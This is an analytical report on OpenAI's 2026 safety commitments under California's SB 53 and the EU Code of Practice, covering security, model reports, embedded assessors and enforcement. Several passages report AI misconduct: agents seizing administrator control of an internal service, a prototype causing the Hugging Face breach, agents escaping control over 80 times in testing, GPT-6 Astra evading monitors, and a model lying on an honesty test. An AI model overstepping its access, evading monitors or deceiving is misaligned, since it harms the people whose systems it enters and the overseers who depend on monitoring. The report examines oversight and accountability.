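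OpenAI says only that it "may" monitor and log the granting of access. This is one weakness, because an intruder who took over an administrator's account might well begin by granting themselves more access. A firm commitment would matter more here than for almost any other item on the list.

The framework promises encryption for all stored weights, but it is also unclear whether OpenAI was encrypting all of them in May. In September, it listed "checkpoint encryption" among the steps it had taken to secure Astra and similar models (OpenAI's safety overview). Checkpoints are copies of a model saved during training. OpenAI hasn't explained whether it had previously left some of them unencrypted or had added a stronger kind of encryption.

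### What the certificates show

OpenAI describes its security programme as "aligned with" four ISO standards, but in the framework it claims certification under only one, ISO 27001. The other three cover cloud services, personal data in public clouds, and privacy management, so they have little to do with preventing the theft of model weights.

To certify a company under ISO 27001, an outside auditor checks that it has a working system for managing security. The company must identify its risks, choose controls to deal with them, make people responsible, and review the results. A SOC 2 Type II audit examines the controls themselves over a period, typically several months. If the company's rule is that two people must approve access to a sensitive system, the auditors take a sample of approvals and check that two people gave them. (A Type I audit looks only at whether the controls are well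 designed on a given date.)

This is useful evidence, because a written rule that nobody follows is a common security failure. But the company decides which systems the audit covers and largely chooses its own controls. OpenAI doesn't specify whether its audits include the research systems where it trains and tests unreleased models. Neither kind of audit shows that the controls would stop a particular attacker.

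OpenAI listed both assurances in May, and in July its own agents gained administrator-level control of an internal service. This suggests the certificates are evidence of good routine security practices rather than of the ability to withstand a capable and persistent intruder. The incident doesn't show that the auditors made a mistake, since the service may have been outside their scope and certification doesn't guarantee that a breach won't happen.

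### The attackers OpenAI has in mind

Commitment 6 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* first requires a company to set a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its defences are meant to stop. These must include non-state outsiders, insiders, and any others the company expects, in light of what its models can do now and will soon be able to do. The company then chooses measures that meet the goal.

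OpenAI's security section follows the second half of this closely. OpenAI promises "appropriate security mitigations to meet the goals described above", but those goals, protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of important assets, would suit almost any company. The framework has an entry on insider threats but names no outside attacker.

Nobody can tell whether the listed controls are sufficient without a named attacker to judge them against. A foreign intelligence service, for example, could bribe or threaten an employee, tamper with hardware before delivery, or spend years on one intrusion. The *Financial Times* reported in early December 2026 that Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems were highly vulnerable to nation-state hackers, according to a headline linked from EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

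OpenAI could have confirmed that it has a security goal and that the goal covers state attackers, without describing how its defences work. There is a respectable reason for keeping the goal private, because if OpenAI aimed to stop criminals but not intelligence services, publishing that would encourage them. The AI Office may well have the goal in the unpublished European framework.

### Three reports on one model

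OpenAI produces up to three kinds of safety document when it releases a model.

| | Model Report | Transparency report | System card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Code of Practice, Commitment 7 | SB 53 | OpenAI's own practice |
| Reader | AI Office | Anyone | Anyone |
| Due | By the time the model goes on the EU market | Before or at deployment | At launch |
| Contents | The model's design and behaviour, the risk assessment, the safeguards, and the reasons for going ahead | Seven basic facts and, from large developers, four summaries about risk | Whatever OpenAI chooses |

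The Model Report is by far the most demanding. In it, the company must explain in detail why it considers the model's risks acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. The company must attach any available reports from outside evaluators and at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The random selection makes it harder to show the regulator only flattering examples. If the company acts in good faith and sends an interim version, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late.

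California requires much less. The law firm Mayer Brown describes the duty as posting a report online before making a new frontier model available to third parties. The report can be short, and a developer can include the required items in a larger document such as a system card.

OpenAI's framework blurs this distinction by saying that OpenAI documents its assessments in a Model Report, "referred to as 'Transparency Reports' under the TFAIA". The two can't be the same document if one is confidential and the other has to be on a public website. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI draws on the same assessments for both and relies on the system card to meet California's requirement, but the framework doesn't say this and would be clearer if it did.

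### Astra's documents against the Californian list

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists eleven items for a large developer's transparency report. OpenAI published a short safety overview and a much longer system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The table compares both documents with the list.

| SB 53 item | Astra's safety documents |
|---|---|
| Developer's website | Yes, OpenAI published them there |
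| A way for people to contact the developer | Not in the overview |
| Release date | Yes |
| Languages | Not in the overview |
| Kinds of output, such as text or images | Not in the overview |
| Intended uses | Partly: the overview discusses browsing and workplace tasks |
| General restrictions on use | Partly: the overview mentions stricter refusals for users flagged as high-risk, and limits for under-18s |
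| Summary of catastrophic risk assessments | Yes, under the Preparedness Framework |
| Results of those assessments | Yes |
| Extent of outside evaluators' involvement | Yes: external jailbreak testing in the overview, Irregular's tests in the system card |
| Other steps taken under the safety framework | Partly: isolation, encryption and monitoring, with no mention of the Governance Framework in the overview |

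The overview is strongest on the difficult items and leaves out some of the easy ones, such as a list of languages, which few readers would consider important to safety. These omissions aren't a breach, because the overview doesn't have to cover every item by itself.

The reference to the Preparedness Framework fits SB 53 less well. The law calls for summaries of assessments carried out under the developer's SB 53 framework, and OpenAI has designated the Governance Framework for that purpose. The difference hardly matters for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where the two frameworks' thresholds are nearly identical, but it does matter for loss of control. The overview contains plenty of relevant evidence on that risk but never connects it to the Governance Framework's three tiers. For example, it reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about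 half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI deserves some credit for including Astra's ability to evade monitors in a summary, since a company could easily have left it out. On 9 September it also revised the system card, which had presumably given too positive an impression, and recorded the changes in a public log. It clarified which alignment tests it had built after training, and added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

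### When a Model Report needs updating

After launch, OpenAI will update the Model Report for a model covered by the AI Act if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the case for accepting the risk. OpenAI's examples are further training that changes what the model can do, new uses or integrations that raise the risk, and a serious incident. The Code's list also includes near misses and the discovery that an evaluation was less informative than the company had thought.

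In addition, OpenAI will check every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It considers an update unnecessary in any of three situations:

- the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update;
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month;
- the model is "similarly safe or safer" under the Code, which roughly means that light tests and a comparison of the models give no reason to think it riskier than an already accepted one.

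Suppose OpenAI completed Astra's Model Report on the day of release. The check would fall around 3 March 2027. If OpenAI had given Astra no significant new training by then, it could leave the report unchanged. It could also do so if it had given Astra significant new training but a more capable model was due on 20 March, and work on the new model's report instead. This is sensible if the new model arrives on time. If the launch slips to the summer, the regulator could be left with an outdated report on a model that people still use, and OpenAI doesn't explain what it would do in that case.

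The Code's own rule is a little stricter. It requires an updated report every six months, with some exceptions, whereas OpenAI promises only to decide whether an update is needed. The Code's exception for an unchanged model applies only if the model's capabilities, propensities (what it tends to do) and "affordances" (which include its tools and access) have all stayed the same. A model with the same capabilities but new access to a company's email and payment systems would not qualify for this exception. OpenAI's version mentions only capabilities, although its separate rule on riskier integrations would cover many of these cases.

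The six-monthly check may not matter much. It applies only to the most capable models, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February, was selling GPT-5.6 Sol by July and released Astra in September. At that pace, a newer model will often overtake an older one before the older one's check is due. Keeping the reports current depends mostly on OpenAI's willingness to notice when its reasons for accepting a risk no longer hold.

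### "May solicit"

In its one-paragraph section on outside experts, OpenAI says it "may solicit and obtain input" from them when it assesses risks or safeguards. This may involve independent evaluators, stress tests of safeguards, and opinions for the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI may also rely on published or commissioned research. Under a literal reading, OpenAI could release a model without consulting any outside experts and still comply with the text.

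That would satisfy California's SB 53, which requires a developer only to describe how it uses third parties. A developer that uses none could comply by saying so.

The Code is much stricter. As the Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises it, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, unless the company has already shown that the model is comparably safe or can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The evaluators must get adequate access, which can include the model's internal activity, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards.

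OpenAI's practice has been better than its wording. It has supported outside evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged tests of long-term autonomy, deception, laboratory planning and hacking.

Outside evaluators may not be free to publish all their conclusions. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the report for confidential material and not for its conclusions. METR didn't change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight", while calling it an excellent step forward.

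### The agreements of November 2026

On 12 September, after details of the Hugging Face breach had come out and Anthropic had promised something similar, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas it wanted assessors to work on and seven principles for their work. One principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

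OpenAI then announced the agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Embedded assessors work inside the company with some of its internal material. Apollo Research, like METR, evaluates AI models. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and Transluce is a non-profit research lab.

| Assessor | Subject | Access | Publication |
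|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Models' internal workings, through Goodfire's own software | Findings as the work proceeds, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
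| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far; a further test of monitoring is planned | Samples of saved models, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Independent, under the agreement's general limits |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models and their raw chains of thought | One report, on released models only |

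The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. A delay is easier to defend when a report describes a security flaw that OpenAI hasn't yet fixed than when it describes a model's motives, which customers might want to know about before the next release.

Apollo negotiated some protection in its terms, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI can remove evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because the finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect what readers can judge. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to describe its own limits as essential to the deal.

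Apollo can't publish a claim from a conversation with an OpenAI employee on that person's word alone. If an engineer says that a monitor was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo has to establish the fact independently, perhaps from the logs, or get a formal statement from OpenAI. If OpenAI refuses to give one, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstanding, but it also gives the company warning of what its staff have been saying.

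According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and must approve the staff who take part. Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI granted or refused. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will get the complete findings, so management can't keep a bad result from the people who oversee it.

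The most serious restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will examine at least one. The research prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was one of these models. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another prototype, the committee would learn of it, but Transluce couldn't tell the public.

### How much narrow access can establish

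Critics soon compared the agreements with Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed really able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone who isn't on an approved list.

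OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the access was deep and covered some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Both descriptions can be true, since an assessor can have deep access to a very small area. But Transluce states that its own access is not comparable to "employee-like" access, so the critics are right about the pledge.

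Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily and the partners are credible, but he thought it fell short of Altman's promise. He added that Goodfire's part looks much like contract work. That seems fair, because the main readers of Goodfire's work are the researchers whose models it examines. This makes the work weaker as an outside check, though it may still make models safer.

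By 4 December Apollo's own head of research, Alex Meinke, was complaining that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", EconoTimes reported. Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might not be able to reach a definitive result.

The complaint is stronger than it may sound. The four claims Apollo is trying to test include that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, and that models have not attempted this during internal use. Apollo might find a clear counterexample to either claim even with narrow access, but to support the claims it has to examine almost all of the training and internal use.

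As a hypothetical example, suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that one of ten equal parts of a model's training encouraged subversion, and that Apollo would certainly notice if it examined the right part. If Apollo examines one part and finds nothing, the reader's estimate should fall only to about 18 per cent. If it examines nine and finds nothing, the estimate should fall to about 2 per cent. A clean report from the current pilot would therefore be weak reassurance, however competent the assessors are, but a bad report would deserve serious attention.

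The agreements also don't replace the evaluation the Code requires. They focus on alignment and monitoring during training and internal use, which mostly concerns loss of control. OpenAI still needs independent evaluators to assess the risks of cyberattacks, weapons and manipulation before it puts a new model on the European market, unless one of the Code's exceptions applies.

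## Which promises bind, who can change them and who enforces them

Outside assessors may discover that OpenAI has broken a promise, but they can't make the company keep it. Only a regulator or a court can do that, and usually only if the promise has some legal force. The first public argument over which of OpenAI's safety promises have that force began in February 2026, within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect.

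### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that the Preparedness Framework requires for models rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only for models that also had long-range autonomy, a condition it had added in the model's system card as a clarification of the framework's wording. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

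The condition makes some technical sense, because a model that loses track of its work after an hour has less opportunity for sabotage. But OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, and The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already topped public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI also handled doubt inconsistently. It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, yet it treated imperfect proxy tests as enough to conclude that the model lacked autonomy.

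Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had read the documents, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". He thought OpenAI should have either admitted that it hadn't followed its plan or changed the plan before the release. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the apparent violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 demands so little. A company can adopt almost any safety plan and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

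The timing of the clarification is the weakest part of OpenAI's case. SB 53 lets a developer amend its framework, but the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. OpenAI complied if the autonomy condition was already in the Preparedness Framework, but if the system card introduced it, OpenAI had changed a safety rule without amending the document that contained it. A court might rule for either side. Courts tend to interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, which would favour the Midas Project, but they also tend to read laws that impose penalties narrowly, which would favour OpenAI.

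Other companies have also narrowed a rule when a release would have broken it. In August 2025 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, published a framework that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. According to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI released a coding model a week later that had lied 71.9 per cent of the time on the test, and argued that the limit didn't apply to coding models. That case was much clearer than OpenAI's, because anyone could compare the model's result with the limit.

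A representative of California's Attorney General, who enforces SB 53, told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The office does not appear to have announced any finding on GPT-5.3-Codex since.

### What changed in May

When OpenAI named the Governance Framework as its SB 53 framework on 28 May, it changed the text that California would hold it to. The new document contains no rule on misalignment safeguards for models classed as High in cybersecurity. If OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex in June, the Midas Project would have had to argue that the mitigations were not "appropriate" or that the residual risk was unacceptable, and OpenAI reserves both judgements for itself.

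The change doesn't excuse anything OpenAI did earlier. The Preparedness Framework was probably OpenAI's SB 53 framework in February, and if so, a court would judge the February release by that text.

It is less clear whether OpenAI could still violate SB 53 after May by breaking the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI writes in the Governance Framework that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices", and refers readers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework for detail on how it governs deployment. In contract disputes, courts generally treat an outside document as part of an agreement only if the agreement clearly adopts it rather than just mentioning it. SB 53 frameworks aren't contracts, but a judge would probably apply a similar test. Under that test, some parts of the Preparedness Framework would count as part of the Governance Framework and others would not.

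| Part of the Preparedness Framework | Link in the Governance Framework | Probable status under SB 53 since May |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-making rules in Appendix B | A direct reference | The best candidate for a binding rule |
| High and Critical thresholds for cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons | Tiers 2 and 3 repeat most of the wording | Binding only as tiers, in the new text |
| Thresholds for AI self-improvement | An indirect mention in the passage on loss of control | Unclear |
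| Misalignment safeguards for High cyber models | None | Probably not binding |
| Halt to development at Critical | None | Probably not binding |

The main argument against treating any of it as binding is that OpenAI designated only the Governance Framework as its SB 53 framework.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI writes that "we do not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold" until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. This describes what the company does, so if it were untrue, the Attorney General could call it misleading without having to show that the Preparedness Framework is binding. OpenAI could still rely on the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

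### The missing risk tiers

In September, the Midas Project made a second set of allegations, this time under the May document, claiming that OpenAI had violated SB 53 at least three times in 2026. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no risk tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

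OpenAI promised less in the Governance Framework than Forlini's article describes. According to the article, OpenAI promised to give every new model a tier in each of four categories, with set mitigations for each tier. But the framework has no tiers for manipulation and doesn't attach safeguards to any tier, and OpenAI promises to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". OpenAI also promises to publish "details" of its assessments at launch, but doesn't specify that these will include the tier.

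The allegation therefore seems weak for cyberattacks and weapons, because readers can infer the tiers from OpenAI's published Preparedness Framework levels. It is much stronger for loss of control, which has no matching levels. OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of that risk, and SB 53 requires it to summarise the results.

OpenAI told *Fortune* that it was "confident" in its compliance, and repeated that the Preparedness Framework was the foundation of its approach.

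This answer creates a difficulty for OpenAI. If assessments under the Preparedness Framework satisfy the duty to report on assessments under the SB 53 framework, then the Preparedness Framework looks like part of the SB 53 framework, and breaching it could break the law. If the two documents are legally separate, OpenAI still has to show where it summarised the assessments described in the Governance Framework. OpenAI could avoid both problems by arguing that one assessment can serve two policies, which is reasonable for cyberattacks. For loss of control, publishing the tier would help.

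### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic divides its promises in a similar way. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first issued in 2023, is a voluntary account of how it intends to manage extreme risks. It wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, to satisfy SB 53. Anthropic keeps the voluntary policy for what it regards as good practice, including where that differs from what regulators require.

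Anthropic separated its voluntary policy from its legal one before SB 53 took effect, so it never had to rely on the voluntary policy for legal compliance. In February 2026, it rewrote the voluntary policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and dropped a commitment to hold back more capable models if its safeguards weren't ready. The change was controversial, but SB 53 did not require Anthropic to justify it because the policy was voluntary. OpenAI left the legal status of its Preparedness Framework uncertain for five months, then referred to the framework in the document that replaced it.

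Both companies are open to the criticism that splitting their commitments between two documents leaves the legally binding one with less substance. A company can put its ambitious promises in the voluntary document, where breaking them carries little legal risk, and put general descriptions in the binding one. This criticism is partly true of OpenAI. Its promise to halt development at the Critical level and its safeguard requirements for High models appear only in the Preparedness Framework. But the Governance Framework covers loss of control, incidents and model reports more fully.

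Supporters of California's approach can reply that a law for a fast-changing technology should leave the details to companies. OpenAI decided to rewrite its Preparedness Framework 16 months after the last revision, which is good evidence for this view. If California had copied the April 2025 thresholds into a statute, the legislature would have had to amend them. Having a separate legal document may also protect the voluntary one, because OpenAI's lawyers would have a reason to remove the most useful sentences from the Preparedness Framework if every sentence in it could lead to a fine.

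These are fair arguments for letting companies write their own rules, but they don't justify vague ones. Under SB 53, a developer can already make a precise promise and change it later, as long as it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change. But the law gives companies no reason to be precise, and Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that some of the companies' commitments seem to have weakened over time.

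### Who is responsible, and who can change the text

OpenAI assigns its legal duties to two subsidiaries. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with SB 53. OpenAI Ireland Limited provides OpenAI's most advanced models in the EU and is responsible for the Code of Practice. The Irish company's board of directors oversees systemic risk for European purposes. OpenAI promises continuing legal and compliance reviews of whether its staff follow the framework, but it doesn't say who conducts them or whether they are independent of the teams that build and release models.

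OpenAI allows the Safety Advisory Group, the Head of Safety Systems, the Head of Preparedness, the Chief Information Security Officer, the Chief Compliance Officer, the General Counsel and executive leadership to propose changes to the Governance Framework. The legal department oversees the process and determines which updates are necessary. Although the relevant passage is headed "Update and approval process", OpenAI doesn't name anyone who has to approve an update.

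Material updates go to the board of the Irish company and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit at the top of OpenAI's structure. They receive the updates "for oversight", which might mean a vote or only a briefing. It is unclear from the published text whether a change could go ahead if a director objected.

OpenAI and the *Financial Times* have disagreed about one of the posts on the list. In August the newspaper reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks from models, in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the newspaper was right, other people could still propose changes to the framework, but it would have lost one of its more specialised overseers.

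OpenAI will record material changes and the reasons for them in a changelog and publish it within 30 days of the update, which matches California's deadline. A change can therefore apply before the public knows of it. Suppose OpenAI raised the threshold for cyber Tier 2 on 1 March, released a model on 10 March and published the change on 31 March. OpenAI would have met the deadline, but outsiders would have spent three weeks judging the model by the old threshold. The AI Office would probably know sooner, because of the Code's five-day rule.

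OpenAI will assess the framework at least once every 12 months from the "Effective Dates" of SB 53 and the Code. For California, the first assessment is due by 1 January 2027. OpenAI doesn't give the Code's effective date. If it means 2 August 2025, when the underlying duties began to apply, the first European assessment was due by 2 August 2026. OpenAI has not promised to publish these assessments, so the public may see a result only if it leads to a material change.

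The assessment covers whether the framework is adequate. For the EU, OpenAI also promises to write and carry out a remediation plan if it finds it has not followed the Code. It makes no such promise for California, although SB 53 is the law that makes following the framework a legal duty in itself.

### The rewrite of the Preparedness Framework

The Preparedness Framework was the first of the two documents to need changing. On 18 August, OpenAI said recent progress had shown the need for an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing policy. It planned, without giving a date, to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment, and to take better account of future models and the environments they work in.

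Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the policy dated back to 2023. Its basic method of capability thresholds did, but OpenAI had changed a good deal else in April 2025, including the list of risks and the criteria for choosing them. The more serious problem was that OpenAI wrote many of the policy's requirements around the release of a model, while by August its most alarming evidence came from models it was still training or testing. OpenAI said its tighter safeguards were part of a broader effort to raise its standards as models improved, not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach.

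OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by early December. When it rated Astra Critical on 1 September, its announcement linked to the page for the April 2025 version. In November, OpenAI explained its current safeguards in a separate publication covering research, internal use and public release. OpenAI has therefore changed many of its practices without publishing a revised policy that includes the changes.

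The delay matters most at the Critical level, where OpenAI had promised to halt development until it specified adequate safeguards. It set out safeguards for Astra in the September announcement, two days before releasing the model. The policy doesn't say where the safeguards must appear, so OpenAI could reasonably argue that this met the promise. But a blog post about one model is a weak substitute for a general standard, because readers can't tell whether the next Critical model will have to meet the same requirements.

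If OpenAI publishes a new version, it will also have to decide what to do about the Governance Framework. The two documents share thresholds and a decision-making process, and OpenAI has committed to keeping the Governance Framework up to date with its policies and procedures. A new Appendix B, for example, would change the rules that the Governance Framework refers to, but not its text. It is unclear whether OpenAI would treat this as a material update and explain it in the changelog.

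OpenAI does not appear to have amended the Governance Framework itself since May. It would have to publish a changelog for any material update, and it has not published one. ConductAtlas' *Document monitoring timeline* (2026), from a service that tracks companies' policies, is weaker evidence because it follows the short web page that introduces the framework and would miss a change to the 20-page document. It lists about 20 changes between July and the end of September. The ones it describes all concern formatting or links to other articles, but it does not describe the five most recent.

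Since May, OpenAI has introduced mandatory monitoring for some training runs, new rules on when staff must pause an activity, and stronger isolation for its research systems. The Governance Framework is general enough that these improvements don't contradict it, but an update adding them would have been useful. Until they are added, OpenAI could abandon them without having to publish a justification under SB 53.

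### Penalties in California and the EU

SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A large developer can incur them by failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited misleading statement, failing to report an incident, or not complying with its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. The Midas Project can accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework, but can't sue over it under SB 53.

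The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for the companies concerned. It is 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue for a developer with $500 million, the lowest revenue that the test captures. The total depends on how a court counts violations. If the missing tiers for three releases were three violations, the maximum would be $3 million. If each day without a required summary were a separate violation, it would reach $100 million after 100 days. No court appears to have decided how to count them.

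The EU's penalties are much larger. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a hypothetical company with $30 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $900 million. OpenAI could argue that only its Irish subsidiary's turnover counts, because that company is the provider. The Commission would presumably want to count the whole group's turnover, as it generally does in competition cases.

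Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has also been able to demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model, and require a company to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. These powers may matter more than the fines, because they let the AI Office examine the full European framework and compare it with what OpenAI does. California's Attorney General can issue subpoenas, but SB 53 does not give the state a comparable power to test a model.

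The Commission could fine OpenAI only if it showed that the company had broken the AI Act, not just the Code, or had refused to cooperate. It must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, so signing and following the Code could reduce a company's fine. The Commission held talks with OpenAI over the summer but does not appear to have announced any fine or formal penalty proceedings.

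### California's lawsuit

California has gone further, mainly by using older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. His office's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), added that the state was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law.

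California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November. His *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation, answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations.

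The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. One likely reason is that SB 53's penalty section allows only monetary penalties, while Bonta also wants court orders requiring OpenAI to change its conduct. SB 53 would also have been an awkward basis for a case about this breach, because the state's emergency office had concluded that OpenAI didn't have to report it.

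The older laws also make the split between OpenAI's two documents matter less. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it had appropriate safeguards while failing to comply with its own internal policies. Under the unfair competition law, a misleading assurance can be unlawful whether it appears in an SB 53 framework, a voluntary policy or a blog post. If the state wins on this point, companies will have a reason to be careful about all their safety promises, and they may also make fewer of them.

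OpenAI made its subsidiary OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with SB 53, but that assignment doesn't determine whom the state will sue. The complaint names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company's main for-profit business, along with up to 100 unidentified parties. It does not name OpenAI OpCo.

### New York and Illinois from 2027

Two more states will regulate OpenAI's safety framework from 1 January 2027. New York's RAISE Act, like SB 53, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks. It gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Large developers must also register with the state.

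New York's shorter deadline will matter only when an event qualifies as an incident, and New York uses the same narrow definition as California. New York would learn of a qualifying event up to 12 days before California's deadline.

Unlike California and New York, Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. Its law, SB 315, is the first state law to do so (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Until now, outsiders have had to infer from system cards, leaks and incidents whether OpenAI was following its framework, but an auditor with access to internal records could check directly.

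OpenAI designed the Governance Framework to meet the basic requirements of "various frontier AI laws", so it could probably adapt the document for both states. But the wording would be a problem in the Illinois audits, because an auditor deciding whether a residual risk was "acceptable" would need a standard that OpenAI has not yet published.
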